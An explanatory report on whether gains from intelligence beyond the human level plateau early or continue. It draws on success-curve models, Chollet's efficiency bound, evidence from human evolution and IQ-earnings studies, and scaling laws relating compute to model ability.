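# How much does intelligence beyond the human level buy? Early plateau or long continued returns

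## What the question is and how the two answers differ

Returns to intelligence are the extra success or value that a reasoner gets from a given increase in ability while its other inputs stay the same. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls these the "marginal returns to intelligence". Most people accept that machines can outdo humans at particular tasks, but they disagree about whether a machine that reasons better than any person would also achieve a great deal more, or only somewhat more. The answer affects forecasts of scientific progress, economic growth and how much power such a machine could gain over people.

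If the first answer, the early plateau, is right, returns level off not far above the best humans on most tasks that matter, because noise, missing data, slow experiments or other people limit the result. If the second, the long structured range, is right, gains continue well past the human level, because many valuable problems far beyond human reach contain regularities that a stronger reasoner could exploit. Both answers are compatible with superhuman chess, but they differ on how many other tasks leave as much room above the human level and how valuable those tasks are.

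### Three links that people often merge

The claim that smarter machines will transform the world depends on three relations. The first, between inputs and ability, is how much better a reasoner becomes with more computing power, data or research effort. The second, between ability and task success, is how much more often a better reasoner solves a given problem. The third, between task success and value, is how much solving a problem improves people's lives or earns them money. Each relation can have its own shape, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

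Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, expects diminishing returns at one end of this chain and growing returns at the other. The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to build and run it, and that the value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If ability a is the logarithm of resources R, each equal step in ability multiplies the resources required by a constant, so returns in ability diminish severely. But if value grew exponentially with ability, as e^(ka), it would grow as R^k, and super-exponential growth eventually outpaces any fixed power of R. Altman can therefore accept that each gain in intelligence takes more resources than the last and still expect increasing returns on spending. Anyone who disagrees with him about those returns has to dispute the links from ability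 to value, since he already accepts the logarithm.

Much of the public argument concerns only the first link. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems in an accelerating loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) recast the issue as how the power of a cognitive system scales with resources and further optimisation, which Yudkowsky has elsewhere called the returns on cognitive investment. Such a loop could stall while each gain in ability was still very useful, or it could run for years and produce minds whose extra ability had few uses.

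Chollet's 2017 essay also shifts between the links, arguing that the context of an application puts a hard limit on how useful software can be. The blog post *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) fairly replies that this is an argument about utility and leaves open whether the capability can exist. People on the other side make the same shift in reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in a 2015 interview that machines exceeding human intelligence could be very powerful relative to us, and gave the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that such talk moves from skill at a task to general intelligence, and then to the ability to pursue a future of the machine's own choosing, without arguing for either step.

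The Manhattan Project illustrates the link from success to value. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an October 2026 op-ed in News India Times, cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80%. Better physicists alone would not have produced a bomb. However, the cost shares do not measure returns. A cheap input can be indispensable, and Robert Oppenheimer told Congress that the scientists had been. A cleverer design for separating uranium might also have reduced the cost of the plants.

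### Success curves, headroom and value density

Take the link from ability to success for a single task. A success curve gives the chance of solving the task as a function of ability, and a convenient form for it is

P(success) = σ((a − d)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, whose graph is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid; a is ability, d is the difficulty of the task on the same scale, and s sets the width of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes an increase in ability of about 4.4s. Psychologists use the same form in item response theory, a method for scoring tests that places people and questions on one scale.

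Every such curve flattens, because a probability cannot exceed one. Scores on any test with a fixed set of questions also flatten, because a system that keeps improving will reach the top score. Flattening on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for an early plateau.

A benchmark score can be misleading even about the tasks that the benchmark samples. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and a system completes each step 90% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the project succeeds about 35% of the time. If the success rate on each step rises to 99%, the project succeeds about 90% of the time, though a benchmark that tests single steps would show a gain of only nine percentage points.

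Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. It is zero in noughts and crosses, which any attentive adult already plays perfectly, but large in chess. The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* observes that Stockfish, a free program, would easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest player in history, and asks whether computers are very good at chess or people are bad at it. Ranking humans against one another doesn't show how much better than them it is possible to be, so before chess engines existed, no one could have worked out the size of the gap from games like Carlsen's.

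Headroom alone does not give value, because a task with vast headroom may be worth nothing to anyone. So the last ingredient is value density, written w(d): how much value lies in tasks at each level of difficulty. Adding up over all tasks, the total value that a reasoner of ability a can expect to obtain is

V(a) = ∫ w(d) σ((a − d)/s) dd.

To find the return on a little more ability, differentiate with respect to a:

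dV/da = ∫ w(d) · (1/s) σ′((a − d)/s) dd.

The factor (1/s)σ′ is a bump centred on d = a with a total area of one. It is nearly zero for tasks much easier than a, which the reasoner already solves, and for tasks much harder than a, which it fails before and after the improvement. The marginal return at ability a is therefore an average of w over difficulties close to a.

The total need not follow a sigmoid just because success on each task does. As success on old tasks levels off, harder ones come into reach, so the total flattens only if valuable tasks become scarce at the higher levels. In this notation, an early plateau means that w falls quickly above the human level, and a long structured range means that it falls slowly or not at all.

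### A worked example

If the success curves are perfectly sharp, a reasoner solves every task up to its own level and none beyond. With the best human at 0 and only the value above 0 counted, V(a) is then the area under w from 0 to a. The densities w = e^(−d) and w = 1/(1 + d) both start at 1, but the first falls exponentially and the second falls more gently. The first gives a total of 1 − e^(−a), and the second gives ln(1 + a).

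| Unit step above the best human | Gain if w = e^(−d) | Gain if w = 1/(1 + d) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Tenth | under 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Total after ten steps | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The first step adds nearly the same value in both columns. An observer who had seen machines move one unit past the best humans, and could measure value only roughly, could not tell which column described the world. By the tenth step, the exponential density adds almost nothing, while the gentle one still adds value. Returns diminish even under the gentle density, where the total reaches 3 only at an ability of about 19, and 4 at about 54. Someone who believes in the long structured range can therefore accept that each step adds less than the one before.

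Wider success curves make the two answers even harder to tell apart. If the density stays exponential but s = 1, so that success rises gradually, the best human already gets 0.31 of the available 1.0 from occasional successes on hard tasks, and the next three steps add 0.21, 0.20 and 0.14. Returns look almost constant for the first two steps even though they are about to fall sharply.

Two of the example's many omissions affect how to read real evidence. First, it treats the difficulty of each task as fixed, but solving one problem makes others easier. Albert Einstein built general relativity on the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had worked out sixty years earlier. Without that geometry, a physicist of any ability would have found the theory far harder to develop. As knowledge accumulates, tasks get easier and more value comes within reach, and a snapshot of w would not include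 that added value.

The other omission has the opposite effect. Whoever first reaches a new level of difficulty finds problems that no one has worked on, and takes the easiest and most valuable ones first. Humans have already done this at the levels they reached long ago. A burst of results just after a machine passes the human level may therefore reflect the backlog of problems at the new level, and the later rate could be much lower.

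The integral also assumes that each task adds value independently, which is wrong wherever one unsolved step blocks the rest. Value may also increase in jumps. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues, citing research on electrification, that technologies usually add little value until they cross a threshold of usefulness, after which local productivity rises quickly but briefly. If that is right, w has spikes, and a flat stretch in V might be the gap before the next one.

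The News India Times op-ed offers one reason w might fall quickly: people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, so it is worth less on the problems that remain. This is plausible, but slow feedback and difficulty are different properties. A mathematical proof, for example, can be extremely hard to find but quick to check. The argument works only if most of the valuable problems beyond human reach have slow feedback, and that would need to be shown.

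### The choice of scale

The tables and curves above rely on a meaningful unit of ability, which this report has not yet defined. If a scale ranks reasoners correctly, any increasing transformation of it does too, but the transformation can change the shape of every curve plotted against the scale.

With the gentle density, total value was V = ln(1 + a), so returns diminish as ability a rises. If we relabel ability as b = ln(1 + a), then V = b and returns are constant. If we relabel it again as c = ln(1 + b), then V = e^c − 1 and returns accelerate. Neither change affects the ranking of reasoners or the value of any task. "Diminishing returns to intelligence" therefore has no meaning until we specify the scale used to measure ability.

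IQ scores don't give a clear meaning to intelligence beyond the human level. An IQ score reports a person's standing among other people, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, and only about eight billion people are alive, so there is nobody whose abilities could show what that score means. Item response theory does better because it ties ability to success rates. On its logistic scale, an increase of one unit, s, multiplies the odds of success on any task by e (about 2.72). This convention has a clear interpretation, but equal changes in odds need not produce equal changes in the results people care about.

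The workable approach is to measure ability by something with its own unit, such as the logarithm of effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency). A claim about returns then becomes a testable claim about how much extra value each doubling of effective compute brings. The drawback is that this defines intelligence as the logarithm of resources, so Altman's first statement becomes true by definition and only his second remains an empirical claim.

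Relabelling the scale changes neither the order of the reasoners nor the ceiling on total value. With the exponential density, no transformation raises the total above 1. Part of the early-plateau view, that only a modest amount of value lies beyond the best humans, therefore does not depend on the scale. The other part, that returns level off *soon*, depends on it entirely.

A deeper objection is that no single line exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) extends Susan Schneider's critique of linear models of AI progress. It expects AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns that do not match human ones. If so, one number for ability is a rough summary, and AI will pass the human level at different times in different domains. The formula can still be applied within a domain, with separate values of a and w for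 theorem proving and for negotiation, for example. Totals across domains then depend on which abilities rise together, and human experience is a poor guide to that.

### Chollet's bound and the replies to it

In March 2026 Chollet argued on social media that people are wrong to picture intelligence as a quantity like height, which can always increase. In the central passage, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and said that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. At some point the ball is nearly spherical. He conceded that smart humans are not quite at the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thought humans could get most of those from external tools.

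The claim rests on a definition that Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, set out in detail. He separates skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a finished program performs a task, and a developer can buy almost any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For each task, his measure takes

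value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and averages the result over possible courses of training and over the tasks in question. The terms in the fraction all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program's information which the system holds before training starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training, as a share of the same total. Generalisation difficulty is the share that remains to be worked out even given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

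The fraction has a ceiling of roughly one, because no learner, however well engineered, can extract more information from the evidence than it contains. All the information in the solution must come from priors or experience, which together form the denominator. For a perfect learner, which absorbs everything relevant at first sight and finishes with the solution, they add up to about one. Generalisation difficulty cannot exceed one, so neither can the perfect learner's fraction. A learner that forgets or needs repetition receives the same information more than once, which increases its denominator.

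Hector Zenil of King's College London gives a similar definition in the Nautilus interview *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). He describes superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at making predictions "where predictions are possible". This definition sets a fixed limit that a system could in principle reach but not exceed.

Even if learning efficiency has a ceiling, this implies less about returns than the ball comparison suggests, because Chollet's framework separates efficiency from several other quantities. A system's scope is the set of valuable tasks it can learn to do well enough. Its potential on a task is the skill of the best program it can produce after ideal training, while optimal skill is the best that any program could achieve. He also lists efficiency in computation, time and energy as separate measures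 that his formula leaves out. Two learners with the same conversion ratio can differ enormously in scope and potential if one takes in a million times more material or works through it a thousand times faster, so both quantities can keep growing after learning efficiency has stopped improving.

The blog post *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), written against Chollet's earlier essay, argues that even simulated humans of average intelligence would speed up scientific discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster.

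Towell accepts that efficiency has a bound and that humans are close to it in some respects, then makes three objections. One is that the bound is specific to a niche. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems, and concludes that human minds suit the problems they evolved to solve and may suit others badly. But the theorem averages over every conceivable problem, most of them patternless, while the problems people care about come from one physical world and share a good deal of structure. The theorem is therefore compatible with human blind spots but doesn't show that any valuable problem lies in one.

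Towell's objection about tools is stronger. A notebook extends storage, but he argues that the human limit is on composition, meaning how many items a person can hold in mind at once and relate to one another, which he puts at about seven. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can still think about how only a handful interact at a time, and so may never notice a pattern that exists only in all 500 together. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from interactions among very many components. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from a large archive of protein structures that people had determined by experiment, so its high skill came from a lot of experience. That answer would preserve Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it would also concede Towell's practical point, because AlphaFold's value came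 from its skill.

Towell also objects that learning efficiently from examples is only one of many dimensions of intelligence, so humans can be near the limit on one and far from it on others.

How close humans are to the limit is unclear. Towell cites scores on ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, putting people at about 85% and AI systems well below. AI systems have since reached the human level on the original puzzles. Even when the scores were current, they didn't measure how far humans were from the limit, because they compared humans with the machines of the day and not with an ideal learner. Chollet's argument also implies that a high machine score doesn't establish efficiency, because it may result from extensive training.

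Chollet's ceiling matters most where experience is scarce and nobody can produce more. There have been few presidential elections, for example, and a learner that already extracts everything from the record gains nothing by thinking faster. The ceiling hardly constrains what a system can achieve where it can generate its own practice, as in games or formal mathematics. So whether or not Chollet is right about the conversion ratio, the question remains which kind of task holds the value.

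### Bounded and unbounded complexity

David Manheim, who writes on risks from AI, draws a different distinction. Superintelligence may be bounded in complexity, so that humans can follow what it produces, or it may be able to scale without such a bound to levels humans could not understand. Chess illustrates the bounded case, because strong players can mostly understand a superhuman program's moves afterwards. Manheim adds that in some domains any designer may have to produce something people can understand. A city exists for its residents, so it would fail if they could not find their way around it, however clever its plan.

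Some chess endgames are also an awkward counterexample. Computers have solved them completely by checking every position, and some of the winning lines run to dozens of moves with no pattern that a human can state. Manheim responds that exhaustive search produced those lines and superior insight had little to do with it. This matters because search takes exponentially more computation as the space of options grows, and the space of possible viruses or molecular machines is vastly larger than that of any endgame. He contrasts the endgames with move 37, a surprising move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like intuition of a kind humans had missed. A stronger mind can find things that we cannot if important domains are full of such moves, but it faces nearly the same limits as we do if they are more like endgames.

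Manheim's division does not correspond neatly to the two answers about returns. A result can be easy to follow once explained and still have been out of reach beforehand. A patient teacher could probably explain the principle of a nuclear reactor to an able scholar of 1600, but no scholar of 1600 would have built one. Bounded complexity is therefore compatible with very large returns. It more directly affects whether people could check a machine's work and object to it in time.

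### Who leans which way

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, describes a split by profession in *The Three AI Pills*. He writes that a large share of employees at the leading AI companies expect AI to do nearly everything better than people within a natural lifetime, while most economists and most people in policy and government take seriously at most what existing systems can already do. This is one participant's impression, and he places himself in the first group. The split is also about how capable AI will become, and only indirectly about what that capability will achieve.

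On the question of returns itself, Chollet leans towards the plateau. So do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think trained humans already forecast events such as elections about as well as anyone could. Yudkowsky leans strongly the other way. Altman's remark about super-exponential value puts him on Yudkowsky's side here, though the two agree on little else. Amodei is somewhere in between. He expects large gains but insists that intelligence works alongside other inputs that can run short.

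*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out the positions in a separate dispute, over an intelligence explosion. The technologist Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each further unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that AI already accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated researchers to speed progress up radically. These positions concern how inputs translate into ability, so a person could agree with Naam about that and with Yudkowsky about what the ability would be worth.

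## What human differences and human evolution show

A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same gross anatomy, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reads this as a sign that returns to better minds were not falling steeply as our ancestors approached the present human level.

Yudkowsky credits most of the gap in ability to better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information, because size alone does not explain it. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger version of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor, had been enough, the change would probably have taken much less time. He also argues that the fourfold difference in brain size is evidence against the view that each equal gain in ability needs exponentially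 more hardware, since *Homo sapiens* did not need a brain a hundred times larger. But this does not refute Altman's logarithm if we measure resources in effective compute, because nobody knows how many doublings of compute the better algorithms were worth.

A human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If further thinking brought little benefit, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms raised the return on additional brain tissue, and that additional thinking still raised reproductive success. The inference is reasonable for the long period in which brains were growing, but as he admits, it gives almost no idea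 of how large the returns were.

He also notes that about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*, so the later improvements did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. However, nobody has measured how much ability increased in each interval, and selection on brains may have intensified, in which case the later gains required more selection than the dates suggest.

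Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes 8,750 generations. If each successive improvement had brought a much smaller advantage, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. However, s measures an advantage in offspring, and Yudkowsky grants that competition for mates can inflate it if everyone prefers the partner who seems even slightly cleverer.

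### How much of the gap culture explains

The Moon landing depended on a huge workforce and centuries of stored knowledge, so it is a poor measure of what one brain can do. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture. People copy skills from one another and keep the improvements, which over many generations produces techniques that no individual could have invented. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people survived using inherited know-how. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich, in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), argue that a society's rate of invention depends on how many people it connects, how accurately they learn from one another and how much their ideas vary.

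History partly supports them. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time without writing or metalworking. Achievement then rose enormously, while brains probably changed little. Yudkowsky mentions evidence that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but he thinks much of this may concern traits such as the ability to digest milk. On the success curve, accumulated knowledge lowers difficulty d, whereas brain evolution raised ability a, so a comparison between chimpanzees and modern engineers mixes the two effects.

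The effects also depend on each other, so nobody can separate them by subtraction. Yudkowsky sets out both sides of the dispute. He argues that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, so culture alone was not enough. A defender of the cultural account can accept this and say that becoming able to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain that further intelligence cannot repeat. Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely past that threshold, since they share knowledge through slow speech and years of schooling. The defender can reply that the step from no accumulation to a little could still matter more than the step from a little to nearly perfect. Yudkowsky then points to the printing press, which only improved communication but came before gains that seem larger than those from speech or writing. This example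 is only suggestive, because much else changed in the same centuries.

A similar dispute is whether human intelligence is already fully general. If a mind that can follow any explicit procedure can think about anything, then minds above the human level could only be faster. Yudkowsky objects that an immortal person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, on an endless paper tape, and still not understand the linear algebra the simulated von Neumann was doing.

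The cultural account weakens the ape comparison considerably. If most of the difference in achievement came from a threshold that humans have already crossed, another equal increase in individual ability might not bring a comparable gain. But the account doesn't imply that the gain would be small. Muthukrishna and Henrich think that accurate copying of skills helps drive invention, and a machine that could copy its skills exactly would have an advantage in this respect.

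### Why human brains stopped growing

One argument for an early plateau is that intelligence made humans dominant, so natural selection should have kept raising it until further increases no longer gave an advantage. On this view, returns fall at roughly the present human level.

The usual reply is that biological drawbacks set the stopping point. A larger head makes birth more dangerous, and a larger brain needs more food. Selection stops raising a trait when the benefit of a further increase no longer exceeds the harm, and the trait's benefit may still be large at that point. A computer can draw far more energy than a body can supply, and childbirth doesn't limit its size. Selection is also slow. At 25 years per generation, the 875 generations in the example above take about 22,000 years for a single, fairly strong mutation, so selection has had limited time to act since complex language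 made intelligence more useful. Individuals can also benefit from the discoveries of clever neighbours without the added birth risk and food needs of a larger brain.

Yudkowsky questions whether the birth canal is what limited human brain size. It would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survive, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He infers that recent selection for larger brains has not been strong, and allows that the reproductive benefit of extra thinking may have levelled off. This gives the plateau argument some support as a claim about offspring, but the number of children people have is a bad proxy for what they achieve. Von Neumann, for example, had one child, and Yudkowsky uses him to mark the far end of human intelligence.

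### Test scores and later success

Comparisons among people in one society hold culture roughly constant. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used data on 48,558 people in four representative cohorts from the United States and the United Kingdom. It found no point above which intelligence stopped helping or did harm in education, occupation, health or social life, contrary to a popular claim that this happens above an IQ of 100 or 120. Any thresholds explained less than an extra 1% of the variation in outcomes and did not reappear from one cohort to another. This finding does not depend on how the IQ scale is labelled, because relabelling cannot make a rising line flat.

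A representative sample of that size contains only about five people at the one-in-ten-thousand level. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, is more informative about this extreme. Researchers gave gifted children of about 13 a university entrance test, which was hard enough to distinguish between children who would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their own age. They followed the children for decades. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who later ran the study, found that even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. High scores may also have helped children get into better schools and find better mentors, so ability need not account for the whole difference.

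The main evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched 59,387 men's scores on a compulsory military test, taken at 18 or 19, with their wages over 11 years around age 40. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about 16% of people exceed. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that ability also did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, professors and members of parliament. The University of Amsterdam (2023) gives luck and social background as the likely explanations.

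The result is easy to misread because it gives the average ability at each level of pay. Returns to ability concern the average pay at each level of ability, which can keep rising even where average ability no longer rises with pay. If 1% of 5,000 moderately able people and 10% of 100 exceptional people reach top jobs, the exceptional people are ten times as likely to succeed but hold only 10 of the 60 top jobs.

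The Swedish work builds on simulations by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012), as Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. In one simulation, early successes make later ones more likely. This barely helps highly skilled agents, who succeed most of the time anyway, but it lifts many lucky agents of moderate skill to the top. As a result, the most successful agents are less skilled, on average, than those with somewhat fewer successes.

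Researchers have not found the plateau in neighbouring countries either. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, applied the same method to Finnish military test scores, with 336,000 men in his strictest sample. Average ability rose with pay, more and more steeply, up to the best-paid 1%, of whom 29% had the top score on a nine-point scale. When he looked instead at how pay varied with ability, it rose at every level, and slightly faster near the top. He called the contrast with Sweden a mystery.

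Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later found the same pattern in Finland and Norway, among more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners. So even where ability rises most steeply with pay, the typical top earner's ability is far from exceptional.

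Swedish chief executives fit that description too. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used military records on about 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and non-cognitive ability, which psychologists judged in interviews from traits such as emotional stability. Science Norway reports that top executives were in the top 17% on cognitive ability alone. In a working paper, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) found that the executives' pay was in the top 0.2% of the population, but that the three traits explained less than a quarter of the pay premium. Pay still rose almost linearly with the traits.

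### Income, discovery and the threshold in mathematics

The measured return to intelligence depends even on which kind of income is counted. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets*, linked Swedish men's test scores to their tax records. The same increase in score went with a percentage rise in capital income about three times as large as the percentage rise in labour income, and still more than twice as large when they compared brothers. This gives some support to the suggestion in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023) that wages become a poor measure near the top, where business profits matter more.

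Pay may be an even worse measure of discovery, because much of a discovery's value goes to people who never pay the discoverer. Wages can therefore level off with ability while useful results keep rising. Terviö cites Finnish research by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with under 1% of men below the median. But counts of discoveries can overstate the benefit of extra ability, because whoever solves a problem first gets the patent and most of the credit. If a rival was a month behind, the winner's extra ability advanced knowledge by only a month.

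Mathematical research seems to have an entry threshold within the range of human ability. Most people could not produce a publishable theorem however hard they tried, many trained people contribute a little, and a few contribute a great deal. If so, other results might require more ability than even the best humans have.

A smooth success curve can produce the same pattern without a sudden jump. If a problem's difficulty is four standard deviations above the average person's ability, and the width s is half a standard deviation, the average person has about one chance in 3,000 of solving it. So the problem would look impossible to most people, but someone three standard deviations above average has a 12% chance, and someone four above has an even chance.

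The threshold argument is also partly circular. Mathematicians treat a problem as open research only if earlier mathematicians have not solved it, so research problems lie near the edge of human ability by definition. However narrow the range of ability in a population, some tasks will be possible only for its best members. We can therefore learn little from the threshold about how much mathematics lies beyond us. We would learn more from knowing how many open problems a reasoner slightly better than the best mathematicians could solve.

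Every study of human differences has the same difficulty, because the human range is narrow. Brain size varies only modestly between people and correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Yudkowsky observes that a brain 25% larger cannot bring superintelligence by itself, because some people already have brains that large. Human data can help estimate the slope of returns near our level, but as with the two value densities compared earlier, we cannot infer from that slope how far the returns continue.

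Pay is even harder to extrapolate because it depends so much on relative position. If every Swede became one standard deviation more able, large companies would still have one chief executive each. The ranking of earners could stay the same, no matter how much more the country could produce.

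## What more computing power buys: better thinking, faster thinking or more copies

Developers can train one AI model with a million times as much computing power as another, so researchers can study how inputs affect ability over a much wider range in AI than in people.

The best-tested pattern in that range concerns prediction. A language model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p), so a confident correct guess has a loss near zero. A scaling law is an equation that predicts the average loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used one in 2022:

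L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The estimated values are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the loss from the model being too small, and the third is the loss from too little text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. E is the loss from whatever nobody could predict from the preceding words, such as which of several suitable adjectives an author chose. Even a perfect predictor would be about as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among e^1.69, or 5.4, equally likely tokens.

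For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which only 0.25 is above the floor. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute could multiply each by about 3.2. The loss would then fall to 1.86. This cuts the total by less than 4%, but it cuts the part above the floor, which is all that any model could remove, by 29%. Halving that part takes about a hundred times the compute.

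A fall of a few per cent in a model's average loss can still bring new abilities, because the improvement may be concentrated in a few important tokens. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a hard step of reasoning. A model that raises its probability of getting those tokens right from 1% to 90% becomes reliable at that kind of reasoning, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045.

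The floor also isn't evidence of a plateau at the human level. People wrote the text, but much of it records things they could not have predicted, such as the results of an experiment. A model with a loss close to E would predict those results as well as the preceding words allow, which is better than the experimenters could. But we can't tell from the formula which abilities appear at which loss. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that scaling laws have predicted the performance of larger models in the same family remarkably well, but that simple versions have failed in other settings.

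### Ability and the logarithm of compute

Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold a year, and they warn that each factor is uncertain.

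A 2026 argument uses this rate to put AI progress and human IQ on one scale. Models typically take about a year to go from 10% to 90% on a new benchmark. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that rise typically takes one order of magnitude (a tenfold increase) of effective compute, with a range of about 0.5 to 2. In item response theory, the chance of answering a single IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Equating the two rises gives roughly 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute. The argument's proponent admits that this is a guess and gives a range of 25 to 100.

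On this estimate, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 900/50 = 18 tenfold increases in compute, or between 9 and 36 across the estimate's range. Exponential growth in compute produces steady growth in ability, so even a fast feedback loop could look undramatic on this scale.

A logarithmic scale also makes differences more meaningful than ratios. A mind at IQ 1000 would be nine steps of 100 points ahead of one at IQ 100, not ten times as clever. At each step, the stronger mind could reliably do tasks that the weaker one reliably failed. A logarithmic scale is therefore compatible with very large practical advantages, but they would take a great deal of computing power.

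Critics object that benchmark curves have this shape by design. Designers don't publish tests that models already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that a test stays useful for a while. They would aim for much the same curve however fast AI was improving. The reply is that the curves are symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm of compute but lopsided when plotted against compute itself, so the logarithm gives the simpler description.

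The reply gives a reason to prefer one axis, but it doesn't justify the exchange rate. Compute has grown exponentially, so its logarithm has risen linearly with time, and a curve that is symmetrical when plotted against time is also symmetrical when plotted against log compute. The 50-point figure also comes from comparing a whole benchmark with a single IQ question. A benchmark with questions of mixed difficulty has a wider curve than any single question in it has, which would make the figure too low.

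Direct testing has found slower progress than even the bottom of the stated range. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives IQ tests to AI models, found that scores on questions kept offline rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The project may understate progress, because models are unusually good at some questions and bad at others, which slows the rise in their total score. But an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction cannot support a forecast of a particular IQ.

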